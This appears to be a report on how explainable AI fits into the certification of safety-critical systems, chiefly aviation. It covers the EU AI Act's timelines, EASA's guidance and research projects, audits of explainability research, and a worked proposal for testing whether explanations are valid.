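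Neither article applies directly to aircraft. The Act leaves existing approval systems in place for aviation, rail and road vehicles. *Article 108*, in Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, amends the EU's main aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. *Article 107* and *Article 109* do the same for road vehicles. EASA describes its notice NPA 2025-07 as a response to the high-risk requirements.

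This wording gives the Commission room to adapt them. Article 14 mentions a stop button that halts a system in a safe state, which makes sense for a factory robot. But when a pilot switches off an automatic landing system 50 feet above the runway, the aircraft is safe only if the pilot can take over immediately. Fully autonomous flight, EASA's Level 3B, would be even harder to reconcile with a literal duty of human oversight.

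*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, mainly because the supporting standards were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of system | How the requirements apply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure | Directly | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk medical devices | Directly, alongside the law on medical devices | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 |
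| Machinery | Through new rules under the machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Aircraft, trains and road vehicles | Through each sector's own rules | Duty to take the requirements into account since 27 July 2026; no common date for the resulting rules |

A nuclear plant could fall into the first row if a model serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. According to the National Law Review, that row also covers employment and credit.

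Article 108 originally added the duty to six articles of the aviation law, and the Omnibus adds it to seven more. The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a safety component. A system meant only to assist users or optimise performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger people. Software that recommends a fuel-saving altitude might therefore fall outside the definition, but a landing aid that could mislead a pilot near the ground would probably still meet it.

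Opaque medical devices could remain on sale in Europe for many years. A maker that sells one unit of a high-risk device before 2 August 2028 can keep selling the same model after that date without meeting Articles 13 and 14, unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit some of the Act's duties where the law on a product already gives equal protection.

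### Why the requirements differ

Severity explains only part of the pattern. A missed stroke can kill, yet the FDA clears opaque devices for detecting strokes. An error usually harms one patient at a time, however, and the device is often one of several checks. A train collision or reactor accident can harm many people at once, so the rail and nuclear industries have mostly kept learned models out of the functions that prevent such accidents.

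The amount of experience a maker can gather matters at least as much. The table below uses the $3/n$ rule to show how much failure-free experience is needed for 95% confidence that each failure rate is below its limit. The limits are illustrative, and the levels of use are rough assumptions.

| System | Limit | Experience needed | Assumed use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray reader | 1 dangerous miss in 1,000 images | 3,000 images | 200 images a day | 15 days |
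| Driverless taxi | 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American average | 250 million miles | 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year | 20 months |
| Railway function at SIL 4 | 1 failure in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 5,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year | 12 years |
| Reactor shutdown system | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands | 400 reactors, each with one demand a year | 75 years |
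| Landing aid | 1 failure in 10 million flight hours | 30 million hours | 1,000 light aircraft, each flying 200 hours a year | 150 years |

A maker of X-ray software can test it on stored images before any patient depends on it, provided that experts have established the right answers. Ghassemi and colleagues' preference for validation is therefore practical in radiology, but much less so for a reactor shutdown system, which needs strong evidence about its design before there is any operating experience. An explanation of the whole model would be most valuable there, but no current method provides one for a large network.

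Explanation is also less necessary when a professional can check the output. A radiologist can look at the scan that the network analysed, and a pilot in clear weather can see the runway. A prediction that a patient will deteriorate tomorrow is much harder to check, because the evidence may be spread over dozens of measurements. For predictions like those of the ventilator model that Jia and colleagues studied, an explanation may be the only practical way for a doctor to question the advice at the bedside.

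Checking an explanation takes time, and the time available differs between industries. A radiologist may have minutes, while a driver may have only seconds. Designers of nuclear plants commonly assume that operators will take no action for up to the first 30 minutes after a fault, while automatic systems protect the reactor. Operators diagnosing a slowly developing problem may therefore have more time to use an explanation than an air traffic controller with two aircraft on converging courses. The automatic shutdown happens far too quickly for anyone to read an explanation.

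These conditions can change within an industry. RecovryAI's application is for patients, who may have neither the training to check its advice nor a doctor with them. If the FDA authorises products like this, it can no longer rely on a professional to catch the model's mistakes, and a convincing explanation could make those mistakes harder for patients to notice.

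## How far does published research answer certifiers' questions?

No regulator in these industries tells makers how to show that an explanation is correct, so makers have to look to published research. Plenty exists, but people who work on both explainable AI and certification doubt that it gives certifiers what they need.

### What the experts said

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports in full the 15 German interviews on explainable AI and certification, held between January and March 2024. The researchers found participants through their own networks, and all the participants came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers rated each person's expertise from 0 to 4. Six people had the top rating in certification and five in AI and explanation, but only one had it in both.

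Besides finding errors, participants had successfully used explanation methods to understand data and to check during development that a model behaved plausibly. Other projects had failed because the intended users couldn't understand the explanations, had no time to study them, or couldn't tell whether a correlation was real. Many participants chose methods that were easy to install. SHAP was common for this reason, although its users knew the criticisms of it and doubted its reliability.

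They disagreed about how much explanations would matter for certification. One group expected them to matter little, either because authorities can set performance thresholds instead or because explanations of complex models can't be complete enough. The other group, which included many who had used the methods successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects and that explanations help to find them. Even this group saw explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost everyone thought that explainability either can't be truly measured or can be measured only with user studies.

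Two participants raised a problem with using heat maps as evidence. Certifiers check whether a maker's evidence meets the standard, and they generally assume that it describes the product correctly. But a heat map can be wrong even when everyone involved is honest. Either the maker has to guarantee that the heat map is correct, which current methods hardly allow, or the certifier has to examine how the maker produced it, which takes expertise that few certifiers have.

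Participants saw promise in formal verification, interpretable models and estimates of a model's uncertainty. Some also had hopes for newer explanation methods, including mechanistic interpretability. Others thought nobody should use AI in high-risk applications.

The related Dagstuhl paper, *AI Certification*, combines these interviews with a study of German companies in carmaking, finance and food manufacturing. The companies wanted specific tools, instructions and performance thresholds. Fresz and colleagues conclude from the two studies that certification will rely mainly on examining the maker's development process.

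*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) interviewed six aerospace and AI specialists, who were more positive and consistently described explainability as fundamental to confidence and regulatory acceptance. The two sets of interviews are compatible, because the aviation group described what approval should require, while many in the German group had tried the available methods and found them inadequate. Six people are too few to represent an industry.

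### Five questions from industry

Researchers have had a written list of industry's questions since 2021. It comes from the certification workgroup of DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The workgroup included engineers from Airbus, Safran, Thales, Renault, Continental and the French railway SNCF, and it met regularly with academic mathematicians and data scientists. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) set out its conclusions in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, which was partly meant to direct research towards certification. The questions on explainability are, in plainer words:

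1. How can a maker ensure that operators can relate an explanation to what they already know about their work?
2. How can it give them the information they need, and no more, for the action they must take in the time available?
3. How much explainability does certification need?
4. When is an explanation acceptable, and how can anyone measure how much confidence it deserves?
5. How can investigators explain what happened after an incident or accident?

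Researchers have answered the first question for a few displays, such as the Hawk agent's display in Project Bluebird, but not in general. Cartocci and colleagues still describe the evidence on visual explanations in air traffic control as limited. A maker can test its own display in a simulator, but it can't cite a published result in place of that test.

The workgroup itself partly answered the question of how much to tell an operator. It said that people taking over from an automated system need to know the situation, why they must take over, what problem the system could not solve, and what they can do. They don't need to know the model's internal logic, and studying it could slow them down. The TAPAS controllers later asked for similar information. EASA's objectives on relevance, detail and timing also cover this, but the maker still has to work out how much information is right.

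Regulators have done more than researchers to settle how much explainability certification needs. The FDA often doesn't require any, and the FAA seems not to have required any for Collins Aerospace's level D network. EASA told Halldale that its assurance requirements depend on a system's authority and its effect on safety. However, the workgroup asked about systems of every criticality, and there is still no answer for the most critical ones, levels A and B.

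Researchers have studied when an explanation is acceptable more than any of certifiers' other questions, but it is still the least settled. Solvers, planted shortcuts and randomised networks can each partly test explanations, but EASA has not adopted any of these tests as a criterion for acceptance.

EASA's recording objectives partly answer the question about investigations, since investigators can run the same fixed network on the recorded images. Delseny and colleagues wanted explanations to reveal the root cause of a failure and, more importantly, its scope. If a landing aid misplaced a corner because of an access road, investigators would need to know which other airports have a road that could cause the same error. A heat map of the accident image can't show this, so they would have to use it as a clue and then test images from many airports, much as DeGrave, Janizek and Lee did with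 X-rays from other hospitals.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from about a decade. They read the 253 whose titles or abstracts had phrases such as "user test" or "human evaluation". Sixteen were off topic, and 128 of the rest had tested explanations on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

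The true share of papers that tested their explanations on people is almost certainly higher. The search terms did not include "user study", probably the most common name for such a test, so the search could have missed papers that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues say that even if the true count were ten times theirs, the share would be only 7%. A more robust finding is that 109 of the 237 relevant papers, or 46%, mentioned human testing or feedback in some form but did not test their explanations on people.

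The newest audit, by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, found a higher share. It examined 617 explainability papers from the three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, using a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

| What the paper did | Share of 617 papers |
|---|---|
| Proposed a new explanation method | 77% |
| Claimed to test whether explanations match the model | 56% |
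| Proposed a new way to score explanations | 17% |
| Ran a user study | 11% |
| Formally defined what it wanted to explain | 11% |

The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. The true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The audit also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Cynthia Rudin, a co-author, has long criticized post-hoc explanations, but bias or misreading could not easily explain a gap as wide as 77% to 11%.

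For development explainability, a certifier may care more about the 56%, because an engineer checking for shortcuts needs explanations that match the network. To test this match, some researchers randomise the network's weights, some remove the highlighted inputs, and some retrain the network without them. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that a method can pass one test and fail another. Tests with people matter too, because a reviewer has to notice the fault that the heat map shows.

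Neither audit's headline figure separates experts from students, or real tasks from simplified ones. A pilot choosing a diversion airport in a simulator provides much better evidence for aviation than a student choosing which of two heat maps they prefer, but both count as human testing. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), the vast majority of user studies recruit non-experts, and many use crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Others had only two or three experts, and many of the 128 simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

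Such opinions are poor evidence. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that most explanations increase users' satisfaction whether or not they are correct, so a wrong explanation could do well in a satisfaction survey. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites a review in which only 5% of 381 papers explicitly focused on evaluating explanation methods in more depth.

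### Why research and certification don't match

One reason is that researchers mostly use public data. In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (2023), a review of visual tools for machine learning, 17% of the papers used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. Another 13% used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, and 11.5% used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) also lists ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as common choices for testing saliency methods.

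These collections are free, familiar and useful for comparing methods, but a good result on ImageNet wouldn't reveal that a method is too coarse for a landing aid. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, Grad-CAM usually produces a map whose cells each cover 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph. That is fine enough to pick out a dog that fills half the picture, but a distant runway may be less than ten pixels wide and could share a cell with an access road beside it.

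Even safety research often comes from another industry. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes a review of 329 publications on AI safety assurance that was dominated by work on self-driving cars. Researchers can now use public runway images from the LARD datasets, but these are mostly synthetic and show good weather.

Academic rewards also favour new methods over careful tests of existing ones. A researcher can invent a variant of SHAP and run it on ImageNet with only a computer. Testing an existing method on 40 pilots takes simulators, ethical approval and months of scheduling, and may show that the method doesn't help. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that cost and slowness discourage user studies, and they want reviewers to recognise evaluation design as a contribution in its own right.

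The same paper includes a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Only three named compliance with regulations as a goal, while 20 wanted to increase trust. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either hadn't checked whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did. Twenty-six found the methods moderately or significantly helpful, though people who had found them useful may have been more willing to answer. Wiggerthale and Reich (2024), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Critical Decision Systems*, likewise found that many applications are meant to improve transparency and usability more than safety.

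When researchers do measure explanations, they often use scores that a certifier can't connect to a safety requirement. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) reviewed eleven surveys of such scores, one of which had identified nearly a hundred scores. Papers sometimes used the same name for different calculations, or different names for the same property.

A popular score called deletion shows the difficulty. Engineers black out pixels in the order in which the heat map ranks them and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a lower area means a better explanation. These made-up figures compare two heat maps for a network that decides whether a photograph contains a runway:

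| Pixels blacked out | Confidence with map A | Confidence with map B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 30% | 70% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 75% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 0% | 0% |
| **Area under the curve** | **0.275** | **0.45** |

Map A gets the better score, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Gipiškis and Kurasova warn that confidence can fall because blacking out part of a picture makes it unnatural, even if the missing pixels didn't matter. A good heat map can also score badly if the network can use the same information from elsewhere in the picture. The standard version of the test needs a network that outputs a probability, so engineers would have to adapt it for one that outputs corner positions. Even if the 0.275 were measured perfectly, a certifier could not use it to work out how often reviewers using map A would miss an access road. Only 12 of the 34 people surveyed by Moshkovitz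 and colleagues used quantitative scores.

Confidentiality keeps the most relevant cases out of the literature. A manufacturer has commercial reasons not to publish its training images, its network's faults or its discussions with an authority. The FAA's issue papers, for example, are usually confidential to the applicant. Researchers therefore rarely learn which explanations an authority accepted or why it rejected others. Medicine has a similar problem. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) notes that many studies use private datasets, which makes their results hard to reproduce. Manufacturers can still share some material, as Collins Aerospace did when it supplied networks for the solver competition.

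Finally, the requirements are often too vague to test. EASA's EXP-17, for example, leaves "validity" undefined. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, a paper by a German research centre and Diehl Aerospace, say that researchers are working without knowing how authorities will regulate their methods, and need to know which questions to ask and at what stage of development. But EASA expects research to produce better explanation methods than the ones it lists, so each side is partly waiting for the other. Two of the German interviewees doubted that technical standards bodies could resolve this, because they saw explainability as more of a social question than a technical one.

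### Should research follow the rules at all?

Some researchers would object that certifiers' current questions are a poor guide to what is worth studying, because rules change and a method that no authority can use today may later prove valuable. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider several similar arguments. One is that many existing methods may be so flawed that trying new ones is more productive than building theory around them. Another is that useful deep learning methods came before the theory that explained them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of its predictions, but explanation research has no comparable measure. They exempt research into the internal workings of networks when its main aim is scientific understanding.

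Influence functions are an example of research that became useful later. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s to estimate how much a single observation affects a result. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017, and four years later Jia and colleagues used them to decide which patients to leave out of their ventilator model's training data. A funding body that supported only work relevant to the safety rules of 1974 would have had no reason to pay for them. Only 2% of the papers in the 2026 audit cover methods that trace predictions back to training data, so a method's popularity among researchers is not a reliable guide to its value either.

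Aviation's rules have also changed to accommodate research. Computer scientists began working on mathematical proofs about programs in the 1960s, and in 2011 RTCA published DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that explains how makers can use such proofs as evidence.

These examples are a good reason not to judge all research by EASA's current objectives, but researchers still need to test their claims. Statisticians could check an influence function by deleting the observation and recalculating the result, and a program proof is either valid or invalid. A paper that presents a heat map as a way to make aircraft safer needs a comparable test, whatever the rules require.

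## How can regulators and operators steer research?

EASA influences research long before it writes binding rules, because manufacturers prepare for what its guidance seems likely to require. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), some applicants had already moved towards knowledge-based AI, which draws conclusions from stored facts and rules, because of aviation's strict safety standards. Regulators and airlines can also steer research deliberately by joining it, paying for it, supplying data or publishing questions for others to answer.

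### Joint projects with a maker

EASA staff and a company study a proposed technology together under an innovation partnership contract. The first such contract with Daedalean ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a landing aid as its example. It produced the first CoDANN report, which introduced the W-shaped process. When EASA published the report, it called this process a "key enabler" for approving machine learning and said it would next generalise the guidelines beyond this use case. In April 2021, EASA invited comments on its first draft guidance for makers.

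The FAA then ran its own project with Daedalean, partly to find out whether the same process could meet the intent of FAA rules. According to Daedalean, the project included flight tests and led to a 140-page report in 2022. Ten months of work with one company had therefore given EASA the structure of its guidance and the FAA a specific process to test.

The second contract ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and covered traffic detection and explainability. EASA was drafting its guidance at the same time, and the two projects informed each other. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* later cited the second report for its examples of explanation methods under EXP-03. But Cima and colleagues had been much less enthusiastic about those methods than their inclusion in the guidance suggests.

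| Method cited by EASA | Assessment in the second CoDANN report |
|---|---|
| Drawing the network's filters | Hardly makes its behaviour easier to understand, but can serve as a sanity check |
| Generating images that strongly activate part of the network | May add little transparency, but can uncover faulty behaviour |
| Finding existing images that do so | Should reveal only errors that training and testing would also have caught |
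| Imitating the network with a simple model around one input | Forces a compromise between accuracy, simplicity and the range of inputs covered |
| Saliency maps | Can expose faults, but some barely depend on the network |

Cima and colleagues warned that engineers who apply such methods blindly may gain unjustified confidence. They suggested using the methods as a statistical test instead. Engineers would first assume that the network uses its data in a way that does not match the operating conditions, then try to gather enough evidence to reject that assumption.

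One of their examples shows why this is a sensible starting point. An aircraft detector mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a roughly cone-shaped part. An engineer who suspects the network has learned the wrong shape can test it on cones, but one who only wants reassurance may stop after seeing a heat map that highlights the helicopter.

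EXP-03 refers to the list of methods but does not set out this test or repeat the warning. EASA calls the list illustrative, but a maker who reads only the guidance could easily think more highly of the methods than the reviewers did. EASA could fix this with little effort by stating each method's known weaknesses beside its name.

EASA has since studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace. The agenda for its AI Days in August 2025 also lists partnership contracts with Boeing on automatic taxiing and with Lufthansa Group on a troubleshooting assistant that uses a language model (EASA, 2025).

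### MLEAP: research made to order

EASA wrote the research questions for its Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project and hired contractors to answer them. They were Airbus's risk-management subsidiary Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, which sells software for checking neural networks. The EU's Horizon Europe programme funded two years of work from May 2022, with a budget that EASA gives as €1.475 million.

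In *The research objectives and expected outcome*, EASA asked for methods and tools to assess whether a model generalises, whether its data are complete and representative, and whether it is robust. It did not ask about explainability. The research team had to try its methods on three aviation examples: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding aircraft damage in photographs, and avoiding collisions between drones.

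Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues describe mixed results in the final report, *MLEAP* (2024). They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative, but no method they tried could isolate even a few of them. Experts still had to interpret the results, and the experiments on speech data produced nothing useful.

The team could calculate precise bounds on generalisation for moderately sized networks, but the bounds for deep networks were inconclusive. Most of the robustness properties that engineers can currently verify apply only near a particular input, so the team recommended combining statistical, formal and expert methods.

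These answers are useful even where the methods failed. EASA asks manufacturers for generalisation bounds, and it now has experiments on aviation examples that show where such bounds stop working. EASA also scheduled the research to fit its own plans. It had already used preliminary results in its draft of Issue 2 when the team published an interim report in May 2023.

EASA has no comparable results for explanation methods. The closest MLEAP came was its work on "relevance", a local form of interpretation. Belkacem and colleagues judged statistical methods unsuitable for assessing relevance, and formal methods suitable only when combined with expert assessment. A second project of this kind could plant shortcuts in the existing aircraft-damage network and measure how often each explanation method reveals them. That would give certifiers the detection rates they lack.

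### Programmes, consultations and standards groups

The SESAR research programme funded many of the experiments in which controllers used explanations. Designers learned a lot from its MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS projects about what controllers like and how much detail they want. None of the three projects measured whether explanations helped controllers reject wrong advice.

Programme organisers can steer research through the call for proposals, which tells researchers what they must do to get funded. In a 2023 call published on the EU research database CORDIS, SESAR asked for new ways to quantify how more automation affects safety and resilience. A call for research on AI explanations could require every team to report how often people follow right and wrong advice, with and without the explanation. Teams could still measure trust and satisfaction, but could not report those alone.

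Horizon Europe also funds ENFIELD, a network of AI researchers. In *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development*, written with a researcher at Boeing in Spain, Neophytides (2026) says that good technical performance cannot replace explainability. The guide also advises developers to contact regulators early, which for a research team means before it has chosen what to measure.

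Outside the EU, authorities have said less about what they want researchers to test. The UK Civil Aviation Authority adopted transparency and explainability as one of its principles for AI in 2024, but a principle does not specify which experiments to run. The FAA's roadmap of the same year has no explainability objectives like EASA's.

Researchers can also respond to draft guidance. EASA allowed ten weeks for comments on Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, and EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* offers a comment-response document alongside the draft. A researcher who thinks "valid explanation" is too vague could help EASA more by proposing a definition and a test than by complaining. Consultations take little effort, but they mostly reach people who already know that the document exists. EASA's scientific committee, which has 11 international experts, has tried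 to reach more people. EASA lists connecting universities with the agency as one of the committee's three areas of work.

Standards groups have more direct influence, because manufacturers will probably follow the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard step by step. In June 2023, the MLEAP team presented its interim results to the group writing that standard. A company with a product to certify can justify years of meetings more easily than a university researcher who needs to publish. Since a paragraph in the standard may affect more aircraft than a paper would, funders could pay for researchers' time at these meetings.

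### What a contest could measure

In 2026, EASA tried a contest called the AI Olympics. Companies entered by filling in a questionnaire, and EASA considered only the first 50 entries. It invited ten finalists to Cologne, where, as Ryan reports, conference attendees voted on the gold, silver and bronze medals. The finalists included the cockpit assistant FOR-DEC AI, a system that analyses safety reports, and Xcert AI, which helps engineers with certification paperwork.

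Watching presentations is a good way for a regulator to learn what companies are building. But viewers cannot tell from a presentation whether an assistant's stated reasons match its computation, and there is no common scale for comparing a cockpit assistant with a paperwork tool.

The annual competition for neural network solvers, in which everyone gets the same problems, is a better model for research on explanations. EASA could release 100 runway networks, plant shortcuts in some of them, and ask entrants which ones are free of shortcuts. Under the solver competition's scoring of plus 10 or minus 150 points, a team that is right with probability $p$ should declare a network clean only if

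$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > 0.9375$$

Teams would therefore have a reason to say when they are unsure, which a certifier needs to know. EASA should also keep some types of shortcut secret, so that no team can win with a tool that only checks for a known one, such as access roads.

### What only operators can supply

Airlines and air traffic services have incident records, flight data and trained staff. They also know exactly what decision an explanation has to support, which is probably the easiest of these to share. For a diversion, an airline might write:

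- The captain has five minutes to choose among three airports while the first officer flies.
- The captain must notice if the software has left out something important, such as other flights heading for the same airport.
- Missing this could mean holding for a long time with little fuel.

A research team that starts from this brief is unlikely to spend a year improving a heat map.

Some operators already contribute to research. Zhang and colleagues included airline pilots in their diversion experiment and learned what those pilots wanted to know, which students could hardly have told them. In Project Bluebird, the British air traffic service NATS works with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, giving researchers access to working controllers. NASA has published recordings from a fleet of regional jets after removing anything that could identify the airline.

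Airlines could also measure what happens after a system enters service. Some operators of large aeroplanes must already run a flight data monitoring programme, in which they routinely analyse recordings from normal flights. EASA suggests using these programmes to evaluate how crews use AI systems. If the recordings include each recommendation and what the crew did next, an airline can count how often crews reject the advice. Someone would then need to judge which rejected recommendations were wrong.

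Confidentiality is the most common obstacle. EASA and Daedalean published 104 of the first CoDANN report's 135 pages. They withheld an appendix on graphics processors from the second, and Cima and colleagues could add it only in January 2024, after Daedalean made it public. MLEAP's researchers first practised on other datasets, partly because the aviation data were harder to get. The type of contract also matters, because a regulator that pays for research can insist on publishing it. EASA owns the MLEAP results and lets anyone reproduce the summary with its disclaimer, whereas Daedalean owns the copyright in the second CoDANN report, and reproducing its images requires written permission.

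Airlines also worry about lawsuits. After a Comair flight crashed in Kentucky in 2006, a federal court refused to keep pilots' voluntary safety reports from the lawyers suing the airline. An airline might create evidence against itself by giving researchers a list of cases in which its crews followed bad advice.

Pilots also have reason to be careful about sharing information that could be used to discipline them. In 2008, a voluntary reporting programme at American Airlines lapsed because the company and the pilots' union could not agree on how far to protect pilots from discipline. EASA's guidance on flight data monitoring calls for a written procedure to protect crew identity, signed by management and the pilots' representatives. A study of how pilots respond to AI advice would probably need a similar agreement.

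Even with names removed, anyone who knows the date of an unusual diversion can work out who was flying. Instead of sharing the records, the airline could run the researchers' program on its own computers and release only the totals. This works well for counting how often an explanation is wrong, but poorly for finding out why, since the researchers cannot look at individual flights.

### Turning EXP-17 into a research question

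EXP-17 asks for valid explanations without defining "valid". Suppose a diversion assistant scores the available airports, recommends the one with the highest score, and shows the pilot one main reason. EASA could ask researchers:

*When the assistant recommends the wrong airport, how often does the explanation name a factor other than the one that most favoured that airport?*

Researchers can check an explanation by making the two leading airports equal on one factor at a time and rerunning the model. These made-up figures are for a case where the assistant ranks a distant airport above a nearer one and gives the nearer airport's crosswind as the reason.

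| Factor made equal | Distant airport's lead |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Crosswind | 5 points |
| Runway length | −2 points |
| Fuel on arrival | 9 points |

Removing the difference in runway length cuts the distant airport's lead by 8 points, more than removing any other difference. An explanation that gives crosswind as the main reason is therefore invalid, even if the crosswind is strong. Researchers should measure the change in the lead as well as whether the recommendation changes, because when two factors are each enough to decide the recommendation, removing only one doesn't change it. The test can still miss factors that matter only in combination. The altered cases also have to be plausible, so researchers may need to change linked factors, such as cloud and visibility, together.

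The pass mark should come from the harm that invalid explanations do. Suppose 200 of every 10,000 recommendations are wrong, and pilots follow 30% of the wrong ones when the explanation is valid but 60% when it is not. If $v$ is the share of wrong recommendations with invalid explanations, the number of wrong recommendations that pilots follow is

$$200\,\big[0.3(1-v) + 0.6v\big] = 60 + 60v$$

If the safety analysis allows 63, $v$ can be at most 5%. This limit has to apply to the wrong recommendations separately, because an assistant could give valid explanations for 99% of all its recommendations and still give invalid ones for half of its wrong recommendations.

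A team can show with 95% confidence that $v$ is below 5% by examining 59 wrong recommendations and finding no invalid explanations, or by examining 181 and finding at most four. A good method is less likely to fail the larger test. If the true value of $v$ is 1%, the method would fail the smaller test about 45% of the time and the larger one about 4% of the time.

If 200 in every 10,000 recommendations are wrong, finding 181 wrong ones takes about 9,050 cases. An airline could supply these by selecting past flights at random and taking one moment from each when the crew could have diverted. The dataset would need to include the aircraft's position and fuel, the weather, and the state of nearby airports. Experienced pilots would then identify the wrong recommendations, which would take about 300 hours at two minutes per case. Few universities could arrange this by themselves, but the cost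 would be modest for a European research programme.

The figures of 30% and 60% are guesses that a simulator trial would have to replace. Pilots would receive wrong recommendations, some with valid explanations and some with explanations that the researchers had made invalid. The trial would need about 40 wrong recommendations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 30% and 60%, or more if each pilot made several of the decisions. If pilots followed the wrong advice equally often in both conditions, validity in this sense would not matter for the decision, and EASA would need a different definition.

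Even if the assistant passed this test, its explanations would not be sufficient, because the test cannot reveal omissions like the traffic at Hanover. To detect those, researchers would need a second test in which the model never receives the important factor.

### How steering can go wrong

A regulator that learns about a technology from one supplier may adopt that supplier's assumptions. Seven of the second CoDANN report's 13 authors worked for Daedalean and six for EASA. The report concentrated on convolutional networks for images because Daedalean's product used them, and EASA's list of example methods for explaining a whole model still covers only those networks. The W-shaped process has had more outside scrutiny. The DEEL workgroup reached compatible conclusions, and EASA has reported successful trials of the process in other aviation applications.

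Numalis, one of MLEAP's three contractors, had a commercial interest in the result because it sells a formal verification tool. It also edits the international standards on the robustness of neural networks. The MLEAP report rates formal methods as suitable for several properties. The report is not promotional, since it also acknowledges that these methods are hard to apply to large models, and another contractor, LNE, is a public laboratory. Even so, EASA should ask people with no product to sell to repeat the most important experiments before it bases a means of compliance on the results.

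Guidance also goes out of date. Cima and colleagues finished their survey of explanation methods in May 2021, and EASA was still citing it in March 2024. Updating the list more often would help, but EASA could avoid much of the problem by specifying a test instead of a method. Engineers can use planted shortcuts to test techniques invented after EASA wrote the guidance.

A fixed test creates a different risk, that makers and researchers will work on passing it and lose sight of safety. A maker could improve its result on the diversion test by showing no explanation whenever the model's reasons are complicated, so a missing explanation must count as invalid. A maker could also tune its explanation software to the published flights, so EASA or a public laboratory should keep the final test cases secret and replace them regularly. It should also compare the test results with flight data from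 service. If explanations score better every year but crews follow just as much wrong advice, EASA should change the test.
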